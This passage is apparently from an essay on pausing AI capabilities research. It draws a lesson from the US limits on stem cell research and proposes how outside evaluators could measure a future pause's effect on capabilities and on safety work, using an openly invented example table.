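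US research on these cells fell an estimated 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. If output stayed that low for two years and then fully recovered, the country lost about eight to ten months' work. The recovery came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and those who worked with partners abroad. So part of the work shifted to people who could find other money or colleagues, and the delay was probably shorter worldwide than in the United States.

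The study didn't measure safety research. The nearest equivalent would be a way to get similar cells without destroying embryos. Shinya Yamanaka's group found one in mice in 2006, but they worked in Japan, so we can't simply credit the American limits. The case also resembles a loss of funding more than a decision by worried insiders to stop. It is relevant to AI mainly as evidence that lost research can be replaced, since most of the measured loss came in the first two years or so of a restriction that lasted until 2009.

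### How to test the next pause

A company could learn much more from its next pause if it prepared the measurements beforehand. It would give outside evaluators its training schedule, including the start date, compute and purpose of each large run. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and METR could hold such a schedule without publishing it. Outsiders would then know whether the company had actually rescheduled a run.

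The evaluators would also need a measure they can take more often than companies release models. One option is to measure every month how much compute the company's newest methods need to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of tasks. They would do this for at least six months before the pause and a year after it starts, and take the same measurements at a company that does not pause.

Suppose company A in the example halts capabilities research for six months while company B continues. Before the pause, the compute each company needed was falling by two-thirds a year. The table shows invented results for a year after the pause began, with the compute needed at the start set to 100.

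| | Expected from the old trend | Measured | Progress made in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which pauses | 33 | 50 | 7.6 months' worth |
| Company B, which continues | 33 | 30 | 13.2 months' worth |

The last column divides the logarithm of the improvement by the logarithm of 3. For example, A's compute fell by half, which gives ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63 years. Comparing A only with its own past gives a delay of 4.4 months. But B went faster than expected, perhaps because AI tools had improved, and A would presumably have sped up too without the halt. Compared with B, A lost 5.6 months, so it made up less than two weeks of its six-month halt.

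B is an imperfect comparison because A's slowdown might affect it too. B might slow down because it has less of A's work to copy, which would make A's delay look too short. It might also hire A's researchers and speed up, which would make the delay look too long. Including several other companies would help, especially some that have little contact with A.

Safety research needs its own measurements. The evaluators would record how many people and chips work on alignment and interpretability, and list monitoring and security separately. Before the pause, both companies would name the open safety problems they hope to make progress on. A year later, experts who don't know which company produced which result would judge what each had learned. If they credited A with 20 solid results in the year before the pause and 27 in the year of the pause, while B went from 20 to 23 without pausing, only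 about four of A's seven extra results would be due to the pause.

The companies should also write down in advance what they expect, for example a delay of at least four months with no fall in safety results. Otherwise a company could call almost any outcome a success. In a six-week pause, the evaluators could check whether people and chips moved to safety research, but they would probably need at least three months to detect an effect on capabilities.
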